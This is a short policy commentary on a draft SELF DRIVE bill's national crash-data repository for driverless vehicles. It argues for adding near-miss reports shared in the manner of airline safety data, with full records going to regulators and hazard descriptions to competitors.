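The draft SELF DRIVE bill would replace the federal crash order with a national data repository that state and local transport agencies could use. Companies would report the miles they drive in commercial service every quarter, which would let anyone calculate crash rates for Tesla as well as Waymo. In return, states could no longer demand crash reports that the repository already covers. This is reasonable if the repository is complete and prompt, but otherwise states would lose their own source of information.

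Besides crashes, the repository should include cases of cars wrongly passing school buses, entering closed lanes or getting stuck at emergency scenes, and of remote assistants giving wrong answers. Companies will resist publishing their near misses, because lawyers and journalists would use the list against them, and a company that looks hard for errors would appear worse than one that doesn't. US airlines face the same problem, and they pool safety data with identifying details removed so that they can learn from each other's near misses.

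Operators of driverless fleets could share reports of near misses in a similar way, but there are so few operators that the details would often identify the company involved. A workable system would give regulators the full records, give competitors a description of each hazard, and publish each company's near misses per mile. An operator preparing to open freeway service could then test its cars against the closures that Waymo's cars had entered.
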